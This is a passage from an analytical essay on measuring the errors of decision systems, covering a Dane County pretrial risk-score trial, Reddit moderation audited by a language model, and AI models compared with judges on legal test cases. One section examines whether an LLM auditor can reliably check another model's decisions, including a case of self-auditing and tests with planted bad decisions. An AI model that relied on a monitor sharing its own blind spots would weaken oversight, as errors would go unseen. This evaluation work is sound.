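The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should see the PSA. The best rule they found would show it only when the scores for missed court dates and re-arrest were fairly high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. This rule would reduce misclassification by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

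The same method can assess any system, including a language model, that can produce a decision for each old case, even if the system did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3 the information used to calculate the PSA and asked it to choose cash bail or release. It, too, chose cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the judges did. However, Llama 3 is a 2024 model, and it received neither the police affidavit nor anything the lawyers said at the hearing. The trial data are public, so researchers could repeat the test with a current model, but it would still be at a disadvantage without the affidavit and the lawyers' arguments.

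### The cost of each mistake

The misclassification rate counts unnecessary cash bail and a new arrest as equally bad. This puts the PSA at a disadvantage, because it recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases while judges without it imposed cash bail in 25 per cent. Suppose an unnecessary cash bail is *c* times as bad as releasing someone who then has a new arrest. Cash bail then reduces the expected harm only for people whose risk of a new arrest is above:

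*c* / (1 + *c*)

If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50 per cent. If unnecessary bail is only a quarter as bad as the other error, it is 20 per cent. In the trial data, 29 per cent of people on signature bonds had a new arrest. If both errors count equally, a judge who gave everyone a signature bond would make fewer mistakes than the real judges, unless more than half of the people who got cash bail would otherwise have had a new arrest.

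The PSA's recommendations may start at too low a level of risk, so the results do not show that it is worse than judges at ranking people by risk. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing an algorithm with judges at the same release rate. Danser and colleagues offer some separate evidence that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

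Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the values of *c* for which the judges clearly do better than the PSA alone, rather than choosing a single value. For re-arrest, an unnecessary cash bail must be at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. A longer preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent re-arrest. The last figure is low largely because violent re-arrests are rare, so most of the extra bail under the PSA would have been unnecessary. Below these values the data are inconclusive, and the PSA alone was never clearly better.

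No trial can determine the right value of *c*. Someone can lose a job over a few weeks in jail, and a new arrest may be for shoplifting or for assault. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the choice of outcome and the choice of accuracy measure are both normative. Reporting the break-even value at least lets readers who disagree with the researchers use a different value of *c*.

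### What bail law asks

Re-arrest is a doubtful measure of whether cash bail was justified. At the time of the trial, Wisconsin's bail statute, reprinted in Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, limited cash bail to the amount necessary to ensure that the defendant returned to court. Judges could impose other conditions of release, such as supervision, to protect the public. A judge following the statute might rightly give a signature bond to someone likely to shoplift again but certain to attend court, yet the decision would be counted as a mistake if that person were re-arrested.

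Missed court dates are closer to the legal question, and using them changes the direction of the result. By the same subtraction, Imai's counts imply that judges with the score made about 0.8 points more mistakes about who would miss court, compared with 1.7 points fewer about who would have a new arrest. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, but an evaluator who ignored sampling error could report that the score helped or harmed, depending on which outcome they chose.

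Re-arrest also depends on the police. They arrest some people who have done nothing and miss others who have committed crimes. If they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be re-arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a system that recommends bail for them will look more accurate than it is.

### Mistakes that bail could not have prevented

Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95 per cent would behave the same way either way. Yet false negatives made up 21 to 22 per cent of cases in the interim data. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, cash bail would have prevented the misconduct in at most about a quarter of these supposed mistakes.

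The misclassification rate misses this because it considers only what people would do on a signature bond. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that also accounts for what would happen if the judge intervened. Suppose the 21-year-old would miss court on a signature bond but attend if he had $300 at stake, while another man would miss court either way. A perfect risk score would rate them equally, but a triage score could recommend cash bail only for the first. When Imai and colleagues applied triage scores to the Dane County data, they reached substantively different conclusions about which policies were best. Using a triage score requires more detailed value judgements, because the evaluator must assign values to the outcomes of both decisions.

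A Virginia study suggests that a tool's effects can also change over time. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), judges who received risk scores for sentencing followed them to some extent at first, but they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and came to use the scores less. An evaluation that ended after a few months could have overestimated the scores' lasting influence.

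*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that separates the effect of the particular value an algorithm reports from the effect of receiving any algorithmic input. The Dane County trial could not separate these effects because judges saw either the correct PSA or nothing. If judges became more careful merely because they had a report, that improvement would have been counted as an effect of the score. The Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial, is conducting randomised studies of the PSA in other jurisdictions, which may show whether its weak performance was specific to Dane County.

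## Reddit moderation and decisions that the rules allow either way

When a moderator removes a post from a website, no later event shows whether the removal was right, whereas researchers can at least look up whether someone missed a court date. Developers therefore usually score a moderation system against what human moderators did. On Reddit, a discussion site where thousands of communities have their own rules and volunteer moderators, this method can count a decision as an error even when the rules allow it.

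Suppose a user of r/AskReddit, a large community for open-ended questions, posts "Lawyers of Reddit, what should a tenant never sign?" One of the community's rules is headed "No questions seeking professional advice". A moderator might remove the post as a request for legal advice, or approve it as an invitation to tell stories. If the moderator removes it and an AI system approves it, a developer who treats the moderator's decision as ground truth will count the AI's approval as an error.

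### Past decisions as labels

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes a typical earlier test. Researchers collected the rules of 95 Reddit communities and, for each community, 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had not. Moderators may have approved a comment that is still online, or they may never have looked at it.

Some researchers write their own labels instead. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the authors independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well (a kappa of 0.813), but each post still received a single label. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers judged only 83.7 per cent to be unsafe. If a developer used Bluesky's decisions as the labels, a system that matched these researchers perfectly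 would be marked wrong on about one in six of those posts.

Moderators also overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities, and counted a case as disputed if two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. The paper describes one case in seven as disputed, but that is based on the share of actions, 13.5 per cent. Each disputed case involves at least two actions, so at most about 8 per cent of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. In most disputes a human reversed a bot. For example, one automatic filter removed a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor".

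These figures do not measure inconsistency in Fischman's sense. In most cases nobody contradicted the first decision, perhaps often because nobody else reviewed it. The communities, most of them political or controversial, had also volunteered to publish their logs.

Alipour and colleagues tested language models by treating the last action in each case as the correct answer. The best of six models scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better on the clear cases, but they cannot tell from a comment's text which moderator acted last. Moderators who reversed a colleague tended to be more experienced, but by only 51 days on average.

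### Checking decisions against the written rules

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (April 2026), Reddit employees O'Herlihy and Català proposed testing whether a moderation model's decision could be derived from the written rules, whatever the human moderator had done. They applied this test to more than 193,000 decisions, none of which Reddit enforced.

A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did the auditing. It received the post, Reddit's general rules, the community's rules and precedents, and the proposed decision. It then had to set out its reasoning, cite a rule, and answer whether the opposite decision could also be justified. Only after that did it place the decision on one of three levels:

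| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Robustly defensible | An explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision |
| 2. Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it |
| 3. Indefensible | No explicit rule authorises it, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that are not in the rules |

The *defensibility index* is the share of decisions at levels 1 and 2. The *ambiguity index* is the share of decisions for which the auditor thought the opposite decision could be justified. Removing the tenant question and approving it might both be at level 2.

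O'Herlihy and Català report results for a random sample of decisions from 398 communities and for a "balanced" sample with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible decisions | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Opposite decision also justifiable | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Model's misses that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
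| Matched the moderator but indefensible | About 6% | 5.8% |

A miss here is a post that the moderator removed and the model approved. O'Herlihy and Català also give 80.6 per cent as the defensible share of all 6,760 disagreements in the balanced sample, so they may be using "false negatives" for disagreements in both directions. The auditor found 5,449 of those disagreements defensible and 1,311 indefensible. A developer who scored the model by its agreement with moderators would have counted all 6,760 as the model's errors.

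The last row shows the opposite problem. In about one decision in seventeen, the model matched the moderator, but the auditor found no support in the rules for their decision. Measuring agreement cannot reveal these cases, just as it could not reveal the errors in Fischman's court of two judges who are always wrong together.

### Why the gap of 46 points is misleading

O'Herlihy and Català call the gap between 45.7 and 92.3 per cent their central result. But F1 is not the share of decisions on which the model and the moderators agreed. It is calculated from the posts that both removed (*TP*), those that only the model removed (*FP*), and those that only the moderators removed (*FN*):

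F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

The F1 formula leaves out posts that both the moderators and the model approved. Suppose that moderators remove 50 of 1,000 posts and a model also removes 50, but only 23 are the same posts. F1 is 46 per cent, although the model and the moderators agree on 946 posts. If the rules are clear and the moderators are always right, 94.6 per cent of the model's decisions are defensible. That is about 49 points higher than F1, even though no case is ambiguous.

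A fairer comparison uses the plain rate of agreement. In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators agreed on 13,139 of 19,899 decisions, or 66 per cent, so the gap is 21 points rather than 33. The other results allow a rough estimate for the random sample. About 7.7 per cent of the model's decisions were indefensible, including about 6 per cent that matched the moderator's, which leaves about 1.7 per cent that did not match. If these were a fifth of all disagreements, as the 79.8 per cent figure suggests, the model and the moderators disagreed on 8 or 9 per cent of posts and agreed on 91 or 92 per cent.

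On ordinary traffic, then, the rates of agreement and defensibility may have been almost equal, with the auditor judging about as many disagreements defensible as agreements indefensible. The finding that four in five misses were defensible is better evidence for the "agreement trap" because it doesn't depend on comparing two different kinds of quantity, though it does depend on the auditor being right.

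### More detailed rules

In a separate experiment, O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor check the same 37,286 r/AskReddit decisions three times, changing only how much of the rules it could read. With headings alone, the ambiguity index was 18.2 per cent. Adding short descriptions lowered it to 8.8 per cent, and the full text, with exceptions and worked examples, lowered it to 7.4 per cent. For removals, the index fell from 32.0 to 10.2 per cent between the headings and the full text.

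An evaluator who gave an auditor only the rule headings would therefore have reported more than twice as much ambiguity as one who supplied the full text. For the tenant question, the full rule might allow users to ask members of a profession for stories but not for help with their own case. AskReddit's moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade, and many other communities may have no such text to add.

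The share of defensible decisions rose only slightly, from 97.4 to 98.1 per cent. More detail mostly turned plausible decisions into robust ones, and the defensibility index does not reflect this change because it counts both as correct.

The ambiguity index also includes cases that may not be ambiguous. For 86 to 90 per cent of *indefensible* decisions, the auditor said the opposite decision could be justified. If the rules support only the opposite decision, the case is clear and the model got it wrong. Leaving these decisions out would lower the random sample's index from 18.3 to about 12 per cent. It would hardly change the AskReddit result, because fewer than 3 per cent of the AskReddit decisions were indefensible.

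### Can one model audit another?

An auditor with the same blind spots as the model it checks will miss that model's mistakes. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that using the same underlying model for both roles can inflate the auditor's confidence, but their appendix describes using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both moderator and auditor on the balanced sample. The calibration results in the appendix are identical to those in the main text, which suggests that the 87.3 per cent came from a model auditing its own decisions.

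They offer four replies to the objection that the index only records the auditor's preferences. The first is that an auditor biased towards the moderation model would have produced a *low* defensibility score, whereas the score was high. This seems backwards, since such an auditor would approve more of the model's decisions and raise the score.

The second reply is stronger. In a survey, 121 people rated the defensibility of 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's (1 would mean identical rankings), so people and the auditor broadly agreed about which decisions were easier to defend. But a correlation does not test the auditor's cutoff for rejecting a case. The two could rank the cases similarly even if people would reject half of them and the auditor only three.

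O'Herlihy and Català also point to the AskReddit experiment, because an auditor that ignored the rules would not have responded to more detail in them. That is fair, but an auditor can respond to the rules and still misapply them. Finally, they reply that a second signal, calculated from the probabilities the auditor assigned to its own words, picked out the same ambiguous cases. This is weak corroboration because both signals came from the same model.

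In one of the study's two further, more informative tests, the researchers planted bad decisions among good ones. The auditor's confidence signal, combined with a check that the cited rule existed, caught 115 of 123 decisions that the researchers had reversed and 54 of 77 with invented justifications, so the auditing process does not approve everything. The decisions with invented justifications that the confidence signal missed were all approvals of posts labelled for removal, and they cited real rules.

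In the other test, the auditor judged each of 100 contested cases 1,000 times. For 44 of them, it called the same decision indefensible in between 10 and 90 per cent of the runs. A single audit would not reveal this reviewer noise. Half of the cases had been chosen because earlier verdicts on them had flipped, so the proportion of such cases would be lower in normal traffic.

A lenient standard, by contrast, can make high scores too easy to get. A model that approves whenever it is in doubt will tend to score well, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. Vague rules also raise scores, since an auditor could defend nearly any decision in a community whose only rule was "be reasonable". A model could score 100 per cent while using its discretion to remove one party's borderline posts and keep the other's, although users would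 have good reason to complain.

Reddit has an interest in the result, because a high score would support more automation. O'Herlihy and Català propose automatic enforcement only in communities where at least 90 per cent of audited decisions are defensible and at most 15 per cent are ambiguous. This would cover 78.6 per cent of decisions in the communities they examined and lower the rate of indefensible decisions from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent. They call this a 64.9 per cent reduction in risk, but the reduction between those two rates is 52 per cent. A community can qualify with only 25 audited decisions. With a sample that small, a community where the true share of defensible decisions was 80 per cent would have about a one in ten chance of reaching the 90 per cent threshold by luck.

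### How the human moderators would score

O'Herlihy and Català do not report a defensibility index for the moderators, but their figures for the balanced sample limit what it could be. To check for ambiguity, the auditor assessed whether the opposite of the model's decision was justifiable. When the model and a moderator disagreed, that opposite decision was the moderator's. The auditor found the opposite decision justifiable in 24.9 per cent of all cases, or about 4,955. Even if all of those were among the 6,760 disagreements, the auditor found no support in the rules for about 1,805 of the moderators' decisions.

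In another 1,154 or so cases, the moderator and the model made the same indefensible decision. Together these make up about 15 per cent of the sample, so the moderators' score could be at most 85 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for the model. If none of the ambiguous cases were among the disagreements, the moderators' score would be about 60 per cent.

By this measure, the model followed the rules better than the people whose decisions usually serve as its labels. That may be true, but moderators also know things that the auditor doesn't. According to Alipour and colleagues, disputes are disproportionately about trolling and "brigading", in which users of one community descend on another to disrupt it. A moderator who recognises the usernames may see a coordinated attack in a comment that looks inoffensive to the auditor.

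Moderators also enforce unwritten rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) took classifiers that predict removals in different Reddit communities and tested them on 50 artificial comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. In 34 per cent of communities, the classifier predicted removal for more than 80 per cent of the comments. The classifiers may have learned a cruder rule than the moderators apply. But if moderators do remove such comments, O'Herlihy and Català's auditor would classify many of the removals as indefensible, because it requires an explicit rule even though it also reads the community's precedents.

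Excluding unwritten norms is reasonable when measuring whether decisions follow the published rules, and users whose posts are removed for mentioning a moderator would probably welcome it. Excluding them is less suitable when predicting whether a community would accept the model as a moderator.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Another approach is to ask several people about each post and keep all their answers. Suppose seven of ten moderators would approve the tenant question and three would remove it. A *soft label* records 70 per cent approval and 30 per cent removal, while a majority label records only "approve". An evaluator using soft labels scores a system by how close its probabilities are to those percentages.

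To collect a *response set*, researchers ask each moderator to mark every answer they consider reasonable, instead of choosing one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a case *indeterminate* when several ratings are reasonable. The seven moderators and the three who disagreed with them might each accept only their own answer, or all ten might accept both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities, even if nobody makes a careless mistake.

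| Label for the tenant question | What it records | If a system removes the post |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Approve | Wrong |
| Soft label | 70% approve, 30% remove | Score depends on how likely it was to remove |
| Response sets, if all ten accept both answers | Both reasonable | Right |
| Response sets, if each accepts only one answer | Approval reasonable to seven, removal to three | Wrong, if at least half must accept an answer |

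The choice of label can change which system appears best. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 tasks that involved rating the output of other AI systems. Models chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than models chosen using response sets. When forced to pick one answer, a person who is unsure whether a comment is toxic might choose "no" where a model chooses "yes", although both would accept either answer.

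Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In simulations for the earlier version, decisions based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30 per cent of items. For choosing between models, using three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the agreement measure.

Soft labels suit a system that estimates how people would react, but they are less suited to one that has to decide. For example, a system that randomly removed the tenant question 30 per cent of the time would match the label perfectly but treat identical posts differently. Response sets come closer to testing whether a decision is defensible, with people in place of the auditing model. However, response sets still record what raters believe the rules allow, so a misreading shared by most raters would count as correct.

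### Appeals against platforms' decisions

Platforms' appeal figures cover many more decisions than any of these studies. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. As with Medicare Advantage insurers, the company reviews its own decisions, and only when somebody complains.

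The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first digital services act* reports that the Centre started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. The Centre assesses whether the platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies.

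Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre issued about 10,285 decisions and ruled against the platform in 88 per cent of them. But 72 per cent of all decisions were default rulings, made without seeing the content. The Centre may rule for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days.

| Disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content | Number | Platform's decision overturned |
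|---|---|---|
| Content left online | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

The 59 per cent figure comes from a heavily selected group of disputes. A user had to know about the Centre and file a dispute on a subject it covers, and it does not cover copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts. The platform then usually had to hand over the content. For suspended accounts, it seldom did so, and the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

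Campaign groups also file disputes in bulk. Three organisations that work against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed, over a third of the total, and won 68 per cent of them. Another group submitted hundreds of racist comments posted around one Champions League football match, and the Centre had overturned Instagram's decision in all 20 it had reviewed. These groups look for content that breaks the rules, so their success rate is weak evidence about the average post.

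Unlike appeals in disability or health insurance, moderation appeals can reveal mistakes in both directions, because people can challenge a decision to leave content online as well as a decision to remove it. However, the Centre's figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones. They also do not show how often the policy would have permitted both outcomes, because each ruling either upholds or overturns the platform's decision. The rulings are not binding, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out, out of 1,000 or more in the three organisations' cases. The platforms may be ignoring clear violations, or some may think their original decisions were defensible.

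Meta's Oversight Board is even less suitable as a source of error rates, because it selects the cases it hears. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board's "summary" decisions cover cases in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected them. An evaluator who counted overturned decisions would mix these reversals with decisions that Meta continued to defend.

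## AI models and judges on test cases with a known legal answer

An evaluator can write a test case in which the law points to one outcome, so that the right answer is settled before anyone decides the case. Appeal bodies and auditing models, by contrast, assess decisions already made. Researchers tested federal judges on such cases and later gave the same cases to language models. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, but legal scholars disagree about whether this means the judges made more errors.

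An evaluator could give the warehouse worker's claim a known legal answer by rewriting her file so that the doctors agree. In one version, both say that she cannot do any work but will recover ten months after falling ill. The definition of disability requires at least twelve months, so the rules require a denial. In another version, both say sixteen months, and the rules require a grant if she meets the other conditions. The evaluator could then vary a fact that should not matter, such as her savings, which do not affect eligibility for Social Security Disability Insurance.

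| | Recovery after 10 months | Recovery after 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| She is about to lose her home | Deny | Grant |
| She has large savings | Deny | Grant |

The difference in grant rates between the columns shows how strongly the law affects decisions, and the difference between the rows shows how strongly an irrelevant fact, the claimant's savings, affects them. An evaluator needs both because a system that denied every claim would ignore the law as well as her savings.

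Comparing the rows is useful even when nobody knows the right answer. If the doctors disagreed again and both outcomes were defensible, a system that favoured the woman facing eviction would still be relying on a factor the rules exclude.

### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) applied this design to 31 US federal judges. The *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the case file. The judges read it on tablets and had 50 minutes to decide. The defendant, an army chief of staff, had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to a separate force in the Bosnian war, knowing that it was attacking civilians. A trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the force's crimes. The only legal question in his appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. The prosecution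 conceded that if it does, he must go free.

Some judges received a precedent that rejected this requirement, and others received one that stated it. The defendant also varied. He was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had expressed no regret and later chaired the United Serbia Party.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendants' characteristics, so an evaluator who read only the reasons would have missed the main influence on the decisions.

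With about 15 judges in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 50 percentage points, by the formula used above for the Home Office pilots, so it could have missed a substantial effect of the precedent. A larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), makes this less likely. It gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and also varied the length of a suggested sentence. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's attributes and the suggested sentence.

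Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality, remorse, later career and contact with NATO, so the results do not show which of these influenced the judges. To test whether an AI system responds to nationality, an evaluator would have to change only nationality.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found the opposite result when 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same case. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, they report that the students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy for the defendant.

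### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, asked 61 federal judges to decide a more ordinary case with a firmer legal answer, a claim after a car accident. The driver and the injured person lived in one state and the accident happened in another, so the judges had to choose which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow a rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is usually the parties' home state when they share one.

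| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. This time they found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In *Law Matters*, a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, the researchers report that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard also tended to decide by the place of the accident. According to Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

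The correct law differs between versions of the case, so the pattern of mistakes can show how someone is deciding. If each version appears equally often, several quite different ways of deciding produce the same overall error rate.

| Way of deciding | Errors under the rule | Errors under the standard | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies each court's own test | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always uses the place of the accident | 0% | 100% | 50% |
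| Always picks the law that pays the plaintiff more | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows look alike, but the evaluator can distinguish them by checking which mistakes occurred. The judge who favours plaintiffs errs only in their favour, while the coin errs in both directions. Giving an AI system the same version many times would also distinguish the two patterns, because only a system that decides like the coin would change its answer.

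### The same cases given to language models

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent and not by sympathy for the defendant. They also tried prompts intended to make it decide more like the judges, but these did not work.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on the accident case. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct outcome every time, under both the rule and the standard, although some other models did not. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a lecture that April, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that some of the judges had made factual as well as legal mistakes.

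A perfect score on this test is good evidence that a model can apply a clear choice-of-law rule and ignore a sympathetic party. It is much weaker evidence of a low error rate in general, because every run used a version of one accident. Running a version a thousand times measures the model's consistency on that version but adds no new legal problems. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases of a given kind, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 different cases of that kind, drawn at random, and find no errors.

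The comparison with the judges was also uneven. Spamann told the judges in the war crimes experiment that he hoped they were "completely unfamiliar with the applicable law", and they could not consult colleagues or other devices. The case closely resembled a real one that may have been in a language model's training data. The experiment's materials and results are now public, so a newer model might recognise the test.

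In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker describe a way to detect when a model relies on memory. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts in each of three areas of law, including hearsay and agreements not to compete. The outcome for each set depends on whether the model is told to apply the rule most states follow, a minority rule or an invented one. A model that has only memorised the usual answer should do well on the majority rule and badly on the invented one, which it cannot have seen applied.

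Results also depend on the instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid. An error rate from such a test therefore describes the combination of model and prompt.

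The models' answers also varied far less than people's. This consistency may not carry over to other tasks, since *Thumb on the scale* found that repeat rulings differed.

### Disputed facts and open questions

The war crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, so nobody had to decide whether the defendant knew about the attacks. Disputed facts like that often decide asylum cases. A judge may accept that a militia persecutes teachers but doubt that the applicant was a teacher. An evaluator could write a transcript and stipulate that the applicant is telling the truth, but a reader might still reasonably disbelieve the applicant. Scores based on that stipulation would then reflect luck as well as skill, unless the file contained decisive evidence such as a genuine employment record.

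Constructed files also contain everything the decision-maker needs, so they do not test whether a system would notice a missing medical report and ask for it, as a good benefits examiner would.

Where the law leaves the outcome open, a test case has no known correct answer, and some researchers use the judges' average instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. Being closer to the average does not show that a model is more accurate, because the average may be wrong. If three judges propose 2, 4 and 9 years, their average is 5, and their proposals differ from it by a mean of 2.7 years. A model that proposes 6 years differs from it by only one. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong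 by 3 years and the judges by a mean of 2.7.

Models may also give different answers to an open legal question. Lawyers have long debated whether a contract is a promise that the parties must keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, who works for a legal technology company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that this debate now extends to language models, so choosing a model is itself an exercise of legal judgement. If two models' answers reflected opposite views, a court that chose between the models would in effect be choosing a view too.

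### Did the judges make more errors?

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. But they accept that when the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion it allows. A Washington Post extract in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* similarly suggests the results could show either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

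The war crimes results show how much depends on this choice. We can compare the judges with a hypothetical model that always follows the precedent, assuming that the precedent had no effect on the judges, that the 45 per cent difference between defendants is in percentage points, and that the groups were equal in size.

| What the law required | Judges' error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
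| The outcome the precedent supported | 50% | 0% |
| The same outcome in every version | At least 22.5% | 50% |
| Neither outcome in particular | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, half the judges should have upheld the conviction and half should have reversed it. If a share *p* of each group upheld it, the first group's error rate was 1 − *p* and the second's was *p*, so the average was 50 per cent whatever *p* is. In the middle row, even if the judges were always right about one defendant, they were wrong about the other 45 per cent of the time, which makes 22.5 per cent overall. The model is wrong whenever it receives the precedent that points the other way.

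Preferring the middle row means believing that the court should have reached its own view of the law regardless of its earlier decision. The file gives some support to this view and to the bottom row, because Spamann and Klöhn call the precedent "weak". Whichever side the precedent went against could challenge it. The defence could argue that the earlier court had not needed to decide the point, and the prosecution could argue that the key passage was taken out of context.

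None of this excuses treating the defendants differently. Horvat's remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on what "aiding and abetting" means. The judges could only convict or acquit, so some may have acquitted out of mercy. But if they considered that a proper use of discretion, at least some of them would probably have mentioned it in their reasons.

Discretion is a better defence of the judges in the accident case. If South Dakota's standard allows either state's law, a judge who always used the place of the accident would have an error rate of zero instead of 50 per cent. The rate for a judge who always favoured the plaintiff would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, since the mistakes under Wyoming's rule would remain. A model that got every case right would still have an error rate of zero, so treating the standard as open can remove the judges' disadvantage but cannot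 make them better than the model. To show that the judges did better, a critic would have to identify cases in which the law *required* a departure from the expected answer.

A test case may have no known legal answer when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses a rule that bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots breaks the rule on any reading, and a barefoot visitor with clean feet does not. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't dirty the floor. An evaluator could use the first two visitors as test cases with known answers, but would have to decide whether wording or purpose should prevail before scoring the third.

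Katz and Zamir's results support the critics better than the accident experiment does, because people in their experiments balanced rules against fairness while the models followed whichever they were told to follow. In the accident experiment, judges given the standard tended to fall back on the place of the accident, which would not be expected if they were weighing the circumstances of each case.

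Posner doubts that strictly following rules makes someone a good judge. Since the models decided like students, he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but that may be because students lack experience with witnesses and evidence, which the experiment did not test. He also objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision, though the war crimes experiment suggests the same about judges. When a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is a reason to have people decide such cases even if a model would make no more errors.

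## Designing an evaluation that does not depend on who appeals

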